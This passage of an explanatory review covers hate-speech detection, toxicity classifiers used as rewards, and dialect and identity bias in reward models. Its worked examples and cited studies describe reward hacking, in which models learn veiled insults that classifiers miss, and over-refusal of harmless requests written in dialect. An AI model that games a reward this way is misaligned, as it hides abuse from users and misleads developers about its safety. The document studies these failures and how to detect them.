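They also tried replacing the experts' labels with the majority vote of the model's own answers. On the Arabic memes, macro-F1 rose to 0.612. On hateful memes, the model caught 64.4% of the hateful ones, down from 72.9%. The model already leaned towards "harmless", so using its majority vote rewarded that mistake. Expert labels can correct such a bias if the experts don't share it.

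### Text posts

For text, a common argument is that reasoning helps most with implicit hate. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports significant improvements on subtle posts when a model reasons before it answers. The drop for the small meme model suggests that a model must already reason well enough to benefit.

In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) asked a model to explain why a hateful post deserved its correct label, then to explain each wrong label as if it were right. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the explanation of the correct label. With three possible labels, 100 posts yield 200 pairs of explanations without any more human work.

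They used 256 posts per label and measured macro-F1 on three tasks:

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Hateful, offensive or normal | Explicit, implicit or no hate | Six kinds of implicit hate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All training posts, labels only | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 256 posts per label, explanations and DPO | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Share of training posts used with DPO | 6% | 7% | 57% |

DPO itself made a clear difference on the first task, where fine-tuning on the same posts without it gave 0.58. But the small shares in the table don't include an earlier stage of training on HateCOT, a collection of more than 52,000 abusive or harmless posts with explanations. The method saves labels on a new task only once that larger collection exists. On two of the three tasks, training on all the labels still worked better.

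Nghiem and colleagues found that over 96% of the explanations agreed with the predicted label. This shows consistency, but it is little evidence that the explanations caused the decisions. Their own method relies on models readily arguing for labels they can identify as wrong.

*RV-HATE* (2026) detects hate speech in text by combining the votes of several modules that look for different features. Reinforcement learning sets how much each module's vote counts for a given dataset, but it does not train a model to reason. The paper reports better results than fixed methods on implicit hate.

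Reasoning models can still use swear words as a shortcut for detecting hate speech. Ye, Song and colleagues found in *Profanity as a cue* that language models did consistently worse on hateful posts without swear words and on harmless posts with them. Rewarding correct labels will discourage this shortcut only if the training data contain enough posts of both kinds. On most other posts, a model can get the right label, and therefore the reward, by reacting to swear words without understanding the post.

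## Can a toxicity score be trusted once it has become the reward?

A toxicity score can be trusted only up to a point once it has become the reward. Training against a toxicity classifier usually makes a model's text less toxic at first, and human ratings support this. But the same training also makes the classifier's mistakes more common in the output, so the score becomes less reliable as it improves. A developer who tests the model with the same classifier won't notice this. Other rewards fail similarly, such as when a model earns full marks for a one-word explanation or a good score for a rewrite that changes the subject. Toxicity classifiers also recognise rude words much better than polite contempt.

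### How training favours a classifier's mistakes

Suppose a model has three replies to a prompt about a religious minority: an overt insult with probability 0.1, a veiled insult with probability 0.1, and a civil reply with probability 0.8. The classifier rates their toxicity at 0.90, 0.05 and 0.15, and the reward is 1 minus that score. The classifier misses the veiled insult, which contains no rude words, and slightly penalises the civil reply, perhaps because it names the minority.

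With β at 0.1, the exact solution to the training objective multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(reward / 0.1). The resulting weights are 0.1 × exp(1), or about 0.27, for the overt insult; 0.1 × exp(9.5), or about 1,336, for the veiled insult; and 0.8 × exp(8.5), or about 3,932, for the civil reply. Dividing by their total gives the veiled insult a probability of about 25%. Mean measured toxicity falls from 0.215 to 0.125, but the share of replies that are insulting rises from 20% to 25%.

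| β | Overt insult | Veiled insult | All insults | Mean measured toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.215 |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 12.9% | 15.3% | 0.155 |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 25.4% | 25.4% | 0.125 |
| 0.05 | about 0% | 48.0% | 48.0% | 0.102 |
| 0.02 | about 0% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 0.055 |

When the KL penalty weight β is 0.5, training reduces the number of insulting replies, as intended. With a much lower β, the overt insults are already gone, and measured toxicity can fall further only if veiled insults replace civil replies. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the same pattern in practice. Early in training, a higher score usually goes with real improvement, but later the score can rise without it. A stronger KL penalty delays this, but it depends only on how far the model has moved, so it penalizes a shift towards veiled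 insults no more than any other shift of the same size.

By the usual tests, training would look successful all the way down the table. Before training, the chance that at least one of 25 sampled replies scores above 0.5 is 93%. At β = 0.1, it is about 0.1%, even though one reply in four is now an insult.

### What human raters found in 2021

The best-known evidence on real models comes from DeepMind. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and reduced its toxicity in three ways, none of which was reinforcement learning:

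- They removed web documents that Perspective scored above a threshold from the training data. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents.
- They drew up to four samples per prompt and used the first that a separate BERT classifier rated below 0.01, or the lowest-rated one if none qualified.
- They steered the model's internal activations with PPLM.

All three together cut the toxicity probability from 87% to 8% on toxic prompts and from 44% to 1% on non-toxic ones. The researchers then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations from each version of the model. High-scoring texts had become rare, so the researchers included more of them and corrected the averages to compensate. Average human toxicity ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the improvement was real.

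High Perspective scores, however, became an unreliable sign of toxicity as detoxification got stronger. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, Welbl and colleagues found that the average Perspective score stayed at around 0.85, while the average human toxicity rating fell almost to zero. Most of the continuations that still scored high were false positives, and many mentioned an identity. With the strictest data filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

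Some of this would happen with any imperfect classifier. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 100 texts in 1,000 are toxic, it flags 90 toxic texts and 9 harmless ones, so 9% of its flags are wrong. If only one text in 1,000 is toxic, about 92% of its flags are wrong. Further optimisation at that stage mostly trains the model to avoid harmless subjects.

Welbl and colleagues did not find that veiled abuse increased, but their sample filter was weak compared with reinforcement learning. Choosing among four samples can make a text at most four times as likely, whereas the loose KL target in Reinforce-Detoxify allowed a text to become many millions of times as likely. Their study therefore doesn't rule out that stronger optimisation would produce more veiled abuse.

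Welbl and colleagues found that detoxification also made the model worse at predicting real text. With the strictest data filter, it predicted about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Its prediction loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones. The loss also rose more for text about some minorities and text in some dialects. Human raters still found the continuations about as grammatical and comprehensible as before, so a model can write fluently even after becoming much worse at predicting some kinds of text.

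Prediction loss can itself hide damage. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts at least a share ε of the model's texts, it can raise the loss per token by at most

−log(ε) / n

where n is the length of the text in tokens. With ε at 0.25 and n at 100, the limit is 0.014, which is hardly noticeable. A filter that rejected every text about actresses could stay within that limit if it still accepted a quarter of all texts. A small change in loss is no proof that a filter is fair.

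Few researchers have repeated the human check since. *AraDetox* (2026) had three native speakers judge Arabic rewrites of offensive posts, and their judgments agreed with the automatic measures. That is reassuring for rewriting, but the agreement may not hold after a model has trained against one of those measures. *CausalDetox* (2026) still measures toxicity with Detoxify alone. *UniDetox* (2025) adds Perspective as a second scorer, which is better, but both classifiers were trained on Jigsaw's data and probably share many mistakes.

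### Hate without rude words

The worked example assumed that a classifier would miss a veiled insult. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, measured how often this happens. They took 4,745 hateful posts from existing collections and used a language model to rewrite each as a calm argument for the same hostile conclusion. They also made two harder versions, one that refers to the targeted group only in coded terms and one that hides the hostility behind disclaimers. The table gives the percentage of posts each detector recognised as hateful.

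| Detector | Original post | Calm argument | Coded group | Disclaimers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HateRoBERTa | 68.9 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| LlamaGuard3 1B | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 57.9 | 27.7 | 70.8 | 42.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7 | 48.9 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Average of 12 detectors | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |

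If one of these detectors supplied the reward, a model could avoid most of the penalty for hateful text by making it sound reasonable. Reasoning alone doesn't solve the problem, since gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers and still flagged only 10.7% of the posts with disclaimers.

The test itself accounts for part of the drop. When Su and colleagues had three annotators check a sample, a majority found a recognisable hostile message in 85% of the calm arguments but in only 64% of the posts with disclaimers. A perfect detector would therefore score well below 100% on the hardest version. The main comparison also contains no harmless posts, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%, and Gemma's high scores may partly reflect a tendency to flag posts whatever their content. The test did not include the newest and largest systems. Even so, the gap between 21% and 64% is too large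 for these objections to explain.

Su and colleagues also gave three models the unstated premise of each argument. Qwen3 4B then recognised 92.4% of the posts with disclaimers, up from 23.0%. Su and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise hostility but fail to infer the premise themselves. This is plausible, but the premise often states the hostile claim openly, which makes hard cases easy to recognise.

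Commercial moderation services have the same weakness. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five of them with five million queries. All five missed too much implicit hate, particularly against LGBTQIA+ people, and flagged too much counterspeech. A reward based on such a service would discourage a chatbot from arguing against hate and fail to penalize hate that is politely worded.

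A better classifier can fix only some of these failures. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) sorts implicit hate by what a reader needs to know to recognise it. Some is recognisable from the words, some requires knowledge of an event or a group, and the rest depends on the situation. For example, calling a woman "brave" for her outfit can be praise or mockery, and a scorer that receives only the sentence can't distinguish the two.

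Adding background knowledge has improved detection slightly. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash write a neutral explanation of each of 21,480 tweets, then gave a classifier both the tweet and the explanation. F1 on the hateful class rose from 0.65 to 0.69, while asking Gemini for the label directly gave 0.65. Context can also remove false alarms. Brook and Markov cite an experiment by Menini and colleagues in which annotators labelled 18% of posts as abusive when they saw the posts alone, and 10% when they also read the surrounding conversation.

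A classifier that misses toxic text can make a detoxification method look better than it is. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) steered GPT-2 with DExperts and gave it prompts from ToxiGen, which contains implicit hate. They counted an output as safe if Perspective scored it below 0.5, and 98.5% passed. But Perspective misses a good deal of implicit hate, so nobody knows how many of the passing outputs were hateful. That is a more serious worry than the 1.5% that failed, which they treat as a sign of weakness in DExperts.

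Surana and colleagues also describe earlier work in which researchers deliberately rewarded a model for harmful text that existing detectors classified as harmless, and the model learned to write it. This shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit a detector's mistakes, but not how often ordinary detoxification does so by accident.

### Perspective API as a research instrument

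Much of the evidence on detoxification depends on one service, Jigsaw's Perspective API, and its scores have changed over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts texts with Perspective in February 2023. The number of prompts counted as toxic fell from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676, a drop of 46% by these counts, though the paper's text gives 49%. The number of full sentences in the highest quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to about 5,000. The texts were the same, but Jigsaw had retrained the model, and the researchers found no announcement that would explain such large changes.

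This affected published rankings. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, had been running for only about six months and had compared 37 language models, scoring each one when it joined. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs, 13 models had different results and 24 changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

Comparisons of detoxification methods were also unreliable. UDDIA, a method published a few months earlier, had a reported average maximum toxicity of 0.332. The same outputs now scored 0.236, and a reader could easily have mistaken the drop for an improvement in the method. Subtracting a fixed amount from old scores would not correct them, because the changes varied by method. Relative to older methods, UDDIA now looked more toxic than before and DAPT looked less toxic.

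Perspective's scores are also hard to interpret. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites 2017 documentation in which Jigsaw said it normalised scores against a dataset that was half toxic. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in that dataset, it means only about a 17% chance on a site where 8% of comments are toxic. The paper also cites a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 80 words. If so, a chatbot trained on its scores could put an insult after that point without lowering its reward. The experiments on GPT-2 used shorter texts, so this limit would rarely have affected them.

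Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers tested it as a detector in 83 of them, used it to evaluate language models in 61, to study online discussion in 50, and to filter training data in 29. The other 18 were critiques. Hartmann and colleagues worry most about the combination of these uses. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless mentions of a group, filtering removes those texts from the training data. The resulting model rarely mentions the group, and Perspective then gives it a good score, so no step in the process reveals the mistake.

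Jigsaw attributes the service's closure on 31 December 2026 partly to lower demand for such a standalone tool. To preserve a record, Hartmann and colleagues collected scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026. They released the scores with text identifiers rather than the texts, which users must get from the original datasets.

The archive will let researchers study Perspective's errors and compare other classifiers with it on the same texts, but it can't score new text. From January, nobody will be able to test a new model on Perspective's scale. To compare a new model fairly with an older method, researchers will need the older method's outputs, or the older model itself, so that they can score both with a new tool. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines, which would solve much of this problem.

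### Possible replacements

The obvious free substitute is Detoxify, which anyone can download and keep unchanged, so it can't be silently retrained. But Hartmann and colleagues note that it was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions and so inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and according to its documentation, it tends to rate swearing as toxic whatever the tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is also free, but its underlying model can change without notice, as Perspective's did.

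Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma can also stay fixed, and they take a written policy as input, so a researcher can state exactly what counts as hate. The result then depends on the policy's wording, so two papers that use the same guard with different prompts are using different measures.

Many researchers now use a general language model as the judge. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) compared ten models with human ratings of 521 sentences. Fifteen people rated the toxicity of each sentence from 1 to 7. The researchers varied the prompt and the rating scale to create 120 versions of the judge. On average, a judge's mean rating was 0.16 points away from the human mean. Perspective's mean was 0.82 points below the human mean, and Detoxify's was 1.03 points below it.

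The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers. Perspective's score does not measure severity, so converting it to a seven-point scale would produce errors even if every estimate were right. Both classifiers were also trained on comments written by people, whereas a language model wrote all the test sentences. The judges are probably better, but by less than the measured gap.

The judges' scores also depended on the scale, the prompt and, most of all, the model. On a scale from −3 to 3, the judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, perhaps because zero looks like "neutral". Detailed prompts with examples reduced the average error from 0.21 to 0.12. A paper that reports a judge's score without naming the model, prompt and scale is therefore hard to compare with any other.

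An error that is the same for every text would not affect training, because only differences between rewards matter. Errors that vary from text to text are dangerous. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite evidence that language-model judges favour longer answers and their own writing, and training would amplify either preference. Their experiment used fixed sentences that no model had learned to tailor to the judge. Good agreement on such sentences is necessary if the judge is to serve as a reward, but it doesn't show how reliable the judge will be once a model is trained to maximise its scores.

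Cost also affects the choice of scorer. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) describes a study of posts on X that replaced Perspective with a language model to measure severity. GPT-4.1 nano agreed best with human ratings, but it cost almost ten times as much as the weaker Gemma 3 4B, so the researchers chose Gemma. A developer who needs millions of scores for reinforcement learning would be tempted to do the same.

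### Independent tests and better rewards

The easiest remedy is to test with a scorer that played no part in training. In the three-reply example, suppose a second scorer gives the overt insult 0.9, the veiled one 0.6 and the civil reply 0.1. Its average barely changes, from 0.230 before training to 0.227 after training at β = 0.1, while the first classifier's average improves by 42%. That gap should prompt someone to read the outputs.

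Checking results with a second scorer works only if that scorer makes different mistakes. Even a related one can help. When Saglam and Kalogerias rescored their results with Detoxify, most of their method's lead over its main rival disappeared. A scorer built on different data and a different definition is a stronger test, such as WildGuard, which the Qwen Team used to check its chatbot. Developers also have to keep the second scorer out of development. If a team trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on it, the team has started to optimise that score as well.

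Human readers are the best check on hidden abuse, although they also disagree with each other. In the DeepMind study, their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A small sample is enough to find a common problem. If a quarter of replies are veiled insults, the chance that 20 random replies include none is about 0.3%. But if only one reply in 1,000 is a veiled insult, someone has to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Welbl and colleagues included extra high-scoring texts, which helps to find false alarms, but finding missed abuse requires people to read texts that the classifier scores as safe.

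Developers can also combine several scorers in the reward itself. In the example, averaging the two scorers and training at β = 0.1 lowers the veiled insult to 1.7% instead of raising it to 25%. But if the second scorer also misses veiled insults, rating this one at 0.10 and the civil reply at 0.15, the veiled insult still rises to 21%. This fits a 2023 result by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited in *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), that using several reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. Once a scorer is part of the reward, it is no longer independent, so the team needs another one for testing.

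*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes searching for the reward model's weaknesses before the main training. A "hacker" model learns to exploit the reward model, while an "auditor" learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal states. During the main training, the auditor withholds the reward for suspicious answers. This should work best when an exploit leaves some trace in those internal states. If a classifier processed a veiled insult exactly like a civil remark, the auditor would have little evidence for telling them apart.

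Beigi and colleagues start from a finished model and use inverse reinforcement learning to find out which features its training rewarded. Their method, IR3, needs only outputs from before and after training:

1. For each prompt, a new reward model receives one answer from the trained model and four from the original, and learns to pick out the trained model's answer.
2. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, splits each reward into contributions from many separate features, only a few of which are active in any one answer.
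3. The researchers compare those contributions in known examples of reward hacking with their usual level, and flag any feature that is more than two standard deviations above it.
4. They train the model again with the flagged features removed from the reward or counted against it.

The first step would give the veiled insult the highest reward of the three replies, because training raised its probability most. Beigi and colleagues tested for excessive caution but not for toxicity. A Llama 2 model trained in the ordinary way refused 23.4% of harmless requests. Penalising the flagged features lowered this to 8.2% and slightly increased refusals of harmful requests. A stronger KL penalty lowered refusals of harmless requests only to 18.2%.

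The method finds only the kinds of hacking that someone has already noticed, since the third step needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples. Beigi and colleagues accept that the recovered reward may differ from the original, because they only need one that explains what changed. For toxicity, a team could use the first step alone to rank the trained model's outputs, and have people read those that rank highest. If any are veiled insults, the team can use them as the labelled examples for the third step.

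## Whose speech do reward models penalise by mistake?

Mistaken penalties fall mostly on harmless text in African American English, harmless mentions of minorities, and slurs that members of a group use about themselves. The evidence is strong for toxicity classifiers and more mixed for reward models fitted to human preferences. Either way, training a language model to optimise the score enlarges the error, and a modest difference in reward can make the model stop using a way of speaking almost entirely.

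### How harmless speech gets a toxic label

African American English, which some researchers call African American Language, is a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation. It is common among African Americans but not limited to them. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, took two large collections of labelled tweets and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and about 0.35 with "abusive" in the other.

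Classifiers trained on these tweets learned the pattern. One of them flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. A developer who compared only overall accuracy would have missed this problem, because the classifier was more accurate on the African American English tweets (94%) than on the white-aligned ones (88%). This is probably because most of the African American English tweets were labelled offensive, so a classifier that flagged nearly all of them would usually match the label.

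Some of the labels were probably wrong to begin with. Sap and colleagues gave three separate groups of crowd workers, about 75% of them white, different instructions for rating the same 1,351 tweets. Workers with ordinary instructions judged that the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings of African American English tweets. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect, and to 30.1% when workers were asked to consider the author's likely race. Some workers with the extra instructions may only have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, but the difference suggests that some workers with ordinary instructions mistook an unfamiliar dialect for rudeness.

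Toxicity ratings also vary with raters' beliefs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study, also led by Sap, in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way.

Identity terms cause errors even when every label is right. People often attack minorities online, so those groups' names appear mostly in toxic comments. If 60 of the 100 training comments that contain the word "gay" are attacks, a classifier can lower its training loss by treating the word as a sign of toxicity. More harmless examples would fix this, but better annotators would not. The error persists in newer models. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), a writer describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B flagged the sentence,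 while Gemma 2 9B did not.

### Scoring tools on paired sentences

Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, compared six scoring tools. Three of them measure toxicity: Perspective, Detoxify, and a version of Detoxify meant to be less biased. These are their scores for two pairs of sentences:

| Sentence | Perspective | Detoxify | Detoxify Unbiased |
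| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I can't forget you" | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| "Cant fuhgit you" | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| "You're white" | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| "You're black" | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The pattern also held on real tweets. Resende and colleagues counted expressions from a dictionary of African American English. The top fifth of Perspective scores started at 0.25 for tweets with none of these expressions and at about 0.55 for tweets with at least one.

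The bias was weaker in transcripts of spoken interviews, but the dictionary may not have measured dialect well there. White speakers from Ohio used its expressions about 0.97 times per sentence, and African American speakers in another collection used them 0.96 times, so many of its entries must be ordinary English words. Two of the three sentiment tools use hand-made word lists and showed less bias than the trained models, presumably because their lists leave out most dialect words.

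### How training enlarges the error

Suppose a model has two equally likely replies to a prompt. Both are civil and say the same thing, one in mainstream English and one in African American English. The first gets a reward of 0.9, and the second gets 0.4 because the classifier wrongly scores the dialect as toxic. The exact solution to the training objective multiplies each probability by exp(reward/β), so the odds of the second reply fall by a factor of exp(0.5/β). This factor is about 2.7 when β is 0.5 and about 148 when β is 0.1.

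| β | Probability of the dialect reply, reward gap of 0.5 | Probability of the dialect reply, reward gap of 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 38% |
| 0.05 | 0.005% | 27% |

A detector with this fault would wrongly flag a fixed share of harmless posts as long as people kept writing the same way, but a model trained against the same score almost stops using the dialect. This would look like progress on the usual measurements. With the larger gap and β at 0.1, average measured toxicity falls from 0.35 to 0.10, although neither reply was toxic.

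A policy learns only from differences in reward between replies to the same prompt. If a reward model lowers the score of every reply by the same amount when the user writes in African American English, this doesn't change what the policy learns. The penalty does harm when the candidate replies differ in dialect, or when the user's dialect makes the reward model rank them wrongly.

### Detoxified GPT-2 on minority dialects

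In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of damage in GPT-2 medium. They tested four detoxification methods: DAPT, PPLM, best-of-10 sampling, and GeDi, which steers the model with a second, smaller language model. None of the four uses reinforcement learning, and all depend on labels from Civil Comments.

Perplexity rose on harmless tweets of every kind. With PPLM, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on those in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on those that mentioned a minority. Some of the increase comes from training on news-site comments and testing on tweets, but that applies to all the tweets, so it doesn't explain why the increases differ.

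Stronger detoxification made the gap wider. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English, and the ratio rose to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength. Raising that strength works roughly like lowering β, so we would expect this result from the two-reply example.

Crowd workers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 half-tweets, 50 in African American English and 50 in white-aligned English, with the original model's. Every detoxified model tended to change the subject after African American English prompts. Raters preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic half as often after these prompts as after white-aligned ones. Welbl and colleagues found a similar disparity in their larger DeepMind model.

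No equivalent experiment seems to have tested a current chatbot before and after training against toxicity. Existing tests examine finished models. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six recent models a passage in African American English and measured which continuation each model assigned a higher probability. All six assigned lower perplexity to the mainstream English continuation. Results varied more when the models had to choose between two continuations. Phi-4 chose mainstream English 60% of the time, Gemma 3 chose African American English 63% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 was close to even.

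These preferences may have little to do with rewards. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training collections, partly because filters remove it disproportionately. A model trained on so little of a dialect will assign it a low probability, whether or not later reward training penalises it.

### Reward models and African American English

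In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models that had done well on RewardBench, a public test in which each prompt has a better and a worse reply. Some were chat models trained with DPO, which can also serve as reward models.

After removing programming questions, the researchers had 1,843 examples. They translated the prompts and replies into African American English with two sets of ten rules, one for grammar and one for spellings that reflect pronunciation. They also used 2,365 texts that people had written in African American English, mostly on Twitter, each paired with a mainstream English version written by someone else. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 in the table is small and one of 0.8 is large.

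| Question | Texts | Result for the 17 reward models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the better reply get the higher score? | Translated | All less accurate in African American English, by 4 points on average; 12 of the drops significant |
| Which version of a text scores higher? | Translated | Mainstream English for all 17, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Which version of a text scores higher? | Written by people | Mainstream English for six, African American English for nine, no clear difference for two |
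| Which reply to an African American English prompt scores higher? | Translated | The mainstream one for all 17, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85 |

Average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74% on text translated from mainstream English into dialect, so the models made nearly a fifth more mistakes. Some of these concerned safety. One reward model scored a refusal higher when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but preferred a reply that gave out a number when it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?". In another case, a sympathetic answer to a question about where to have a sick dog put down scored higher than a refusal in mainstream English, but lower in translation. A chatbot trained on such scores could learn to refuse harmless requests more often when people write in a dialect.

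The scores for whole texts are harder to interpret, because the bias nearly disappears for human-written texts. African American English speakers had given the spelling rules only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. A reward model that penalises odd spelling of any kind would produce the same results, and adding random misspellings to the mainstream texts would have tested this. The human-written texts are also an imperfect test, because they were mostly tweets and the researchers had to score them as replies to an empty prompt. Mire and colleagues treat the results on translated texts as the main evidence, but the mixed results on human-written texts seem a good reason to be less certain.

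It is also debatable whether a chatbot should answer in the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which African American English speakers rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. Reward models' preference for replies in standard English may therefore partly match what users want. Their loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because nobody benefits when a reward model scores the worse answer higher.

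A newer test found a smaller and less consistent bias. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) used ten reward models of 3 to 70 billion parameters to score reasoning problems in both dialects, keeping the answer the same. Eight of the ten showed a significant difference, but its direction depended on the task. Algorithm problems scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored slightly higher in African American English. All the effects were small, at 0.25 or less, and would cancel out in training because only the question changed. Elle's more worrying result is that language models in every family tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved fewer problems in African American English. In a test of nine smaller models, the dialect lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while random typing errors or translation into another language lowered it by at most 1.2.

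### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for biases that nobody had thought to test for. They had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those based on Gemma 2 have about 256,000.

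Two models from the same developer ranked tokens very differently. One put "love" and "wonder" near the top, and slurs, "Hitler" and words for rape at the bottom. The other put "freedom" first, and its lowest-scoring tokens were mostly fragments of computer code. But the first model also placed "blacks" among its lowest-scoring tokens, close to "killers", and the second placed "homosexuals" second from last in the part of the ranking that the researchers list.

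Christian and colleagues compared reward models with people using data from a website where about 12,500 visitors had chosen between pairs drawn from roughly 7,500 things, people and concepts. Two reward models put a random pair of these items in the same order about 78% of the time. A reward model agreed with the visitors about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Visitors ranked "Black people" at about 203, while the models' average rank was 6,591.

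The visitors were not a representative sample, and a group of people is an odd answer to the question. The low rank also doesn't prove hostility. A search for one model's lowest-scoring short answers found "Jews" both for the greatest thing ever and for the *worst* thing ever. A model that had learned contempt for Jews should have given the word a high score for the worst thing ever. Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training causes the low scores, because the names of minorities appear so often in the replies that annotators reject. The reward model would then learn to penalise any mention of these groups, and a chatbot trained on it may avoid talking about them.

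Guard models, which can also supply a reward, differ just as much. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7% of texts that mentioned Central Americans and 82.7% of those that mentioned East Asians. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the texts that mentioned Central Americans, but flagged those that mentioned East Asians at close to its usual rate. Some of the texts may have been hostile. Even so, chatbots trained with these two guards would learn very different things about when they can mention East Asians.

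### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes use a slur among themselves to show pride or belonging, a practice linguists call reclamation. The same words also appear in insults, so a classifier needs to identify who is speaking and why. In *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) ran a competition to detect reclaimed slurs in posts about LGBTQ+ topics. Five people labelled each post, and the majority decided the label. They came from a pool of 165 that the organisers tried to balance between LGBTQ+ people and others.

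| Language | Posts | Reclaimed | Agreement | Best macro-F1 from the text alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italian | 1,811 | 19% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 15% | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| English | 1,711 | 9% | 0.16 | 0.64 |

A program that never detected reclamation would score 0.48 in English, so 0.64 is a weak result. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) describes one entry, which scored 0.62 overall. It found only 32% of the reclaimed uses in English, and 70% of the posts it marked as reclaimed were not. A platform that relied on it to exempt reclaimed slurs would still block most of them and let through some real abuse.

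The Italian scores are high partly because a program could do well by memorising words. Some Italian spellings appeared only in reclaimed uses, while "trans" was reclaimed in just 5 of 456 cases. Some systems also used users' profile descriptions, available in Italian and Spanish, to help show who was speaking. More than half of these systems did worse with the descriptions than without them, and the largest gain was about 0.03. Several teams blamed profiles with no relevant information, such as "Music lover".

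The low agreement on the English labels also limits how well any system could do. For example, one post labelled "reclaimed" is from someone who says they use an anti-trans slur only when working on their cars. The post is friendly towards trans people, but it is hard to see how it reclaims the word.

### Whose judgement should set the reward?

If annotators disagree this much, a developer has to choose whose opinion the reward will represent. Most datasets use the majority label from whichever annotators were available. This is cheap, produces millions of labels, and predicts fairly well what an average reader will object to, which matters on a site for the general public. But people with relevant knowledge get outvoted. Suppose 15% of raters recognise a friendly use of a slur and the rest take it for abuse. With five random raters, the informed ones will form a majority less than 3% of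 the time, and hiring more raters from the same pool would make that even less likely.

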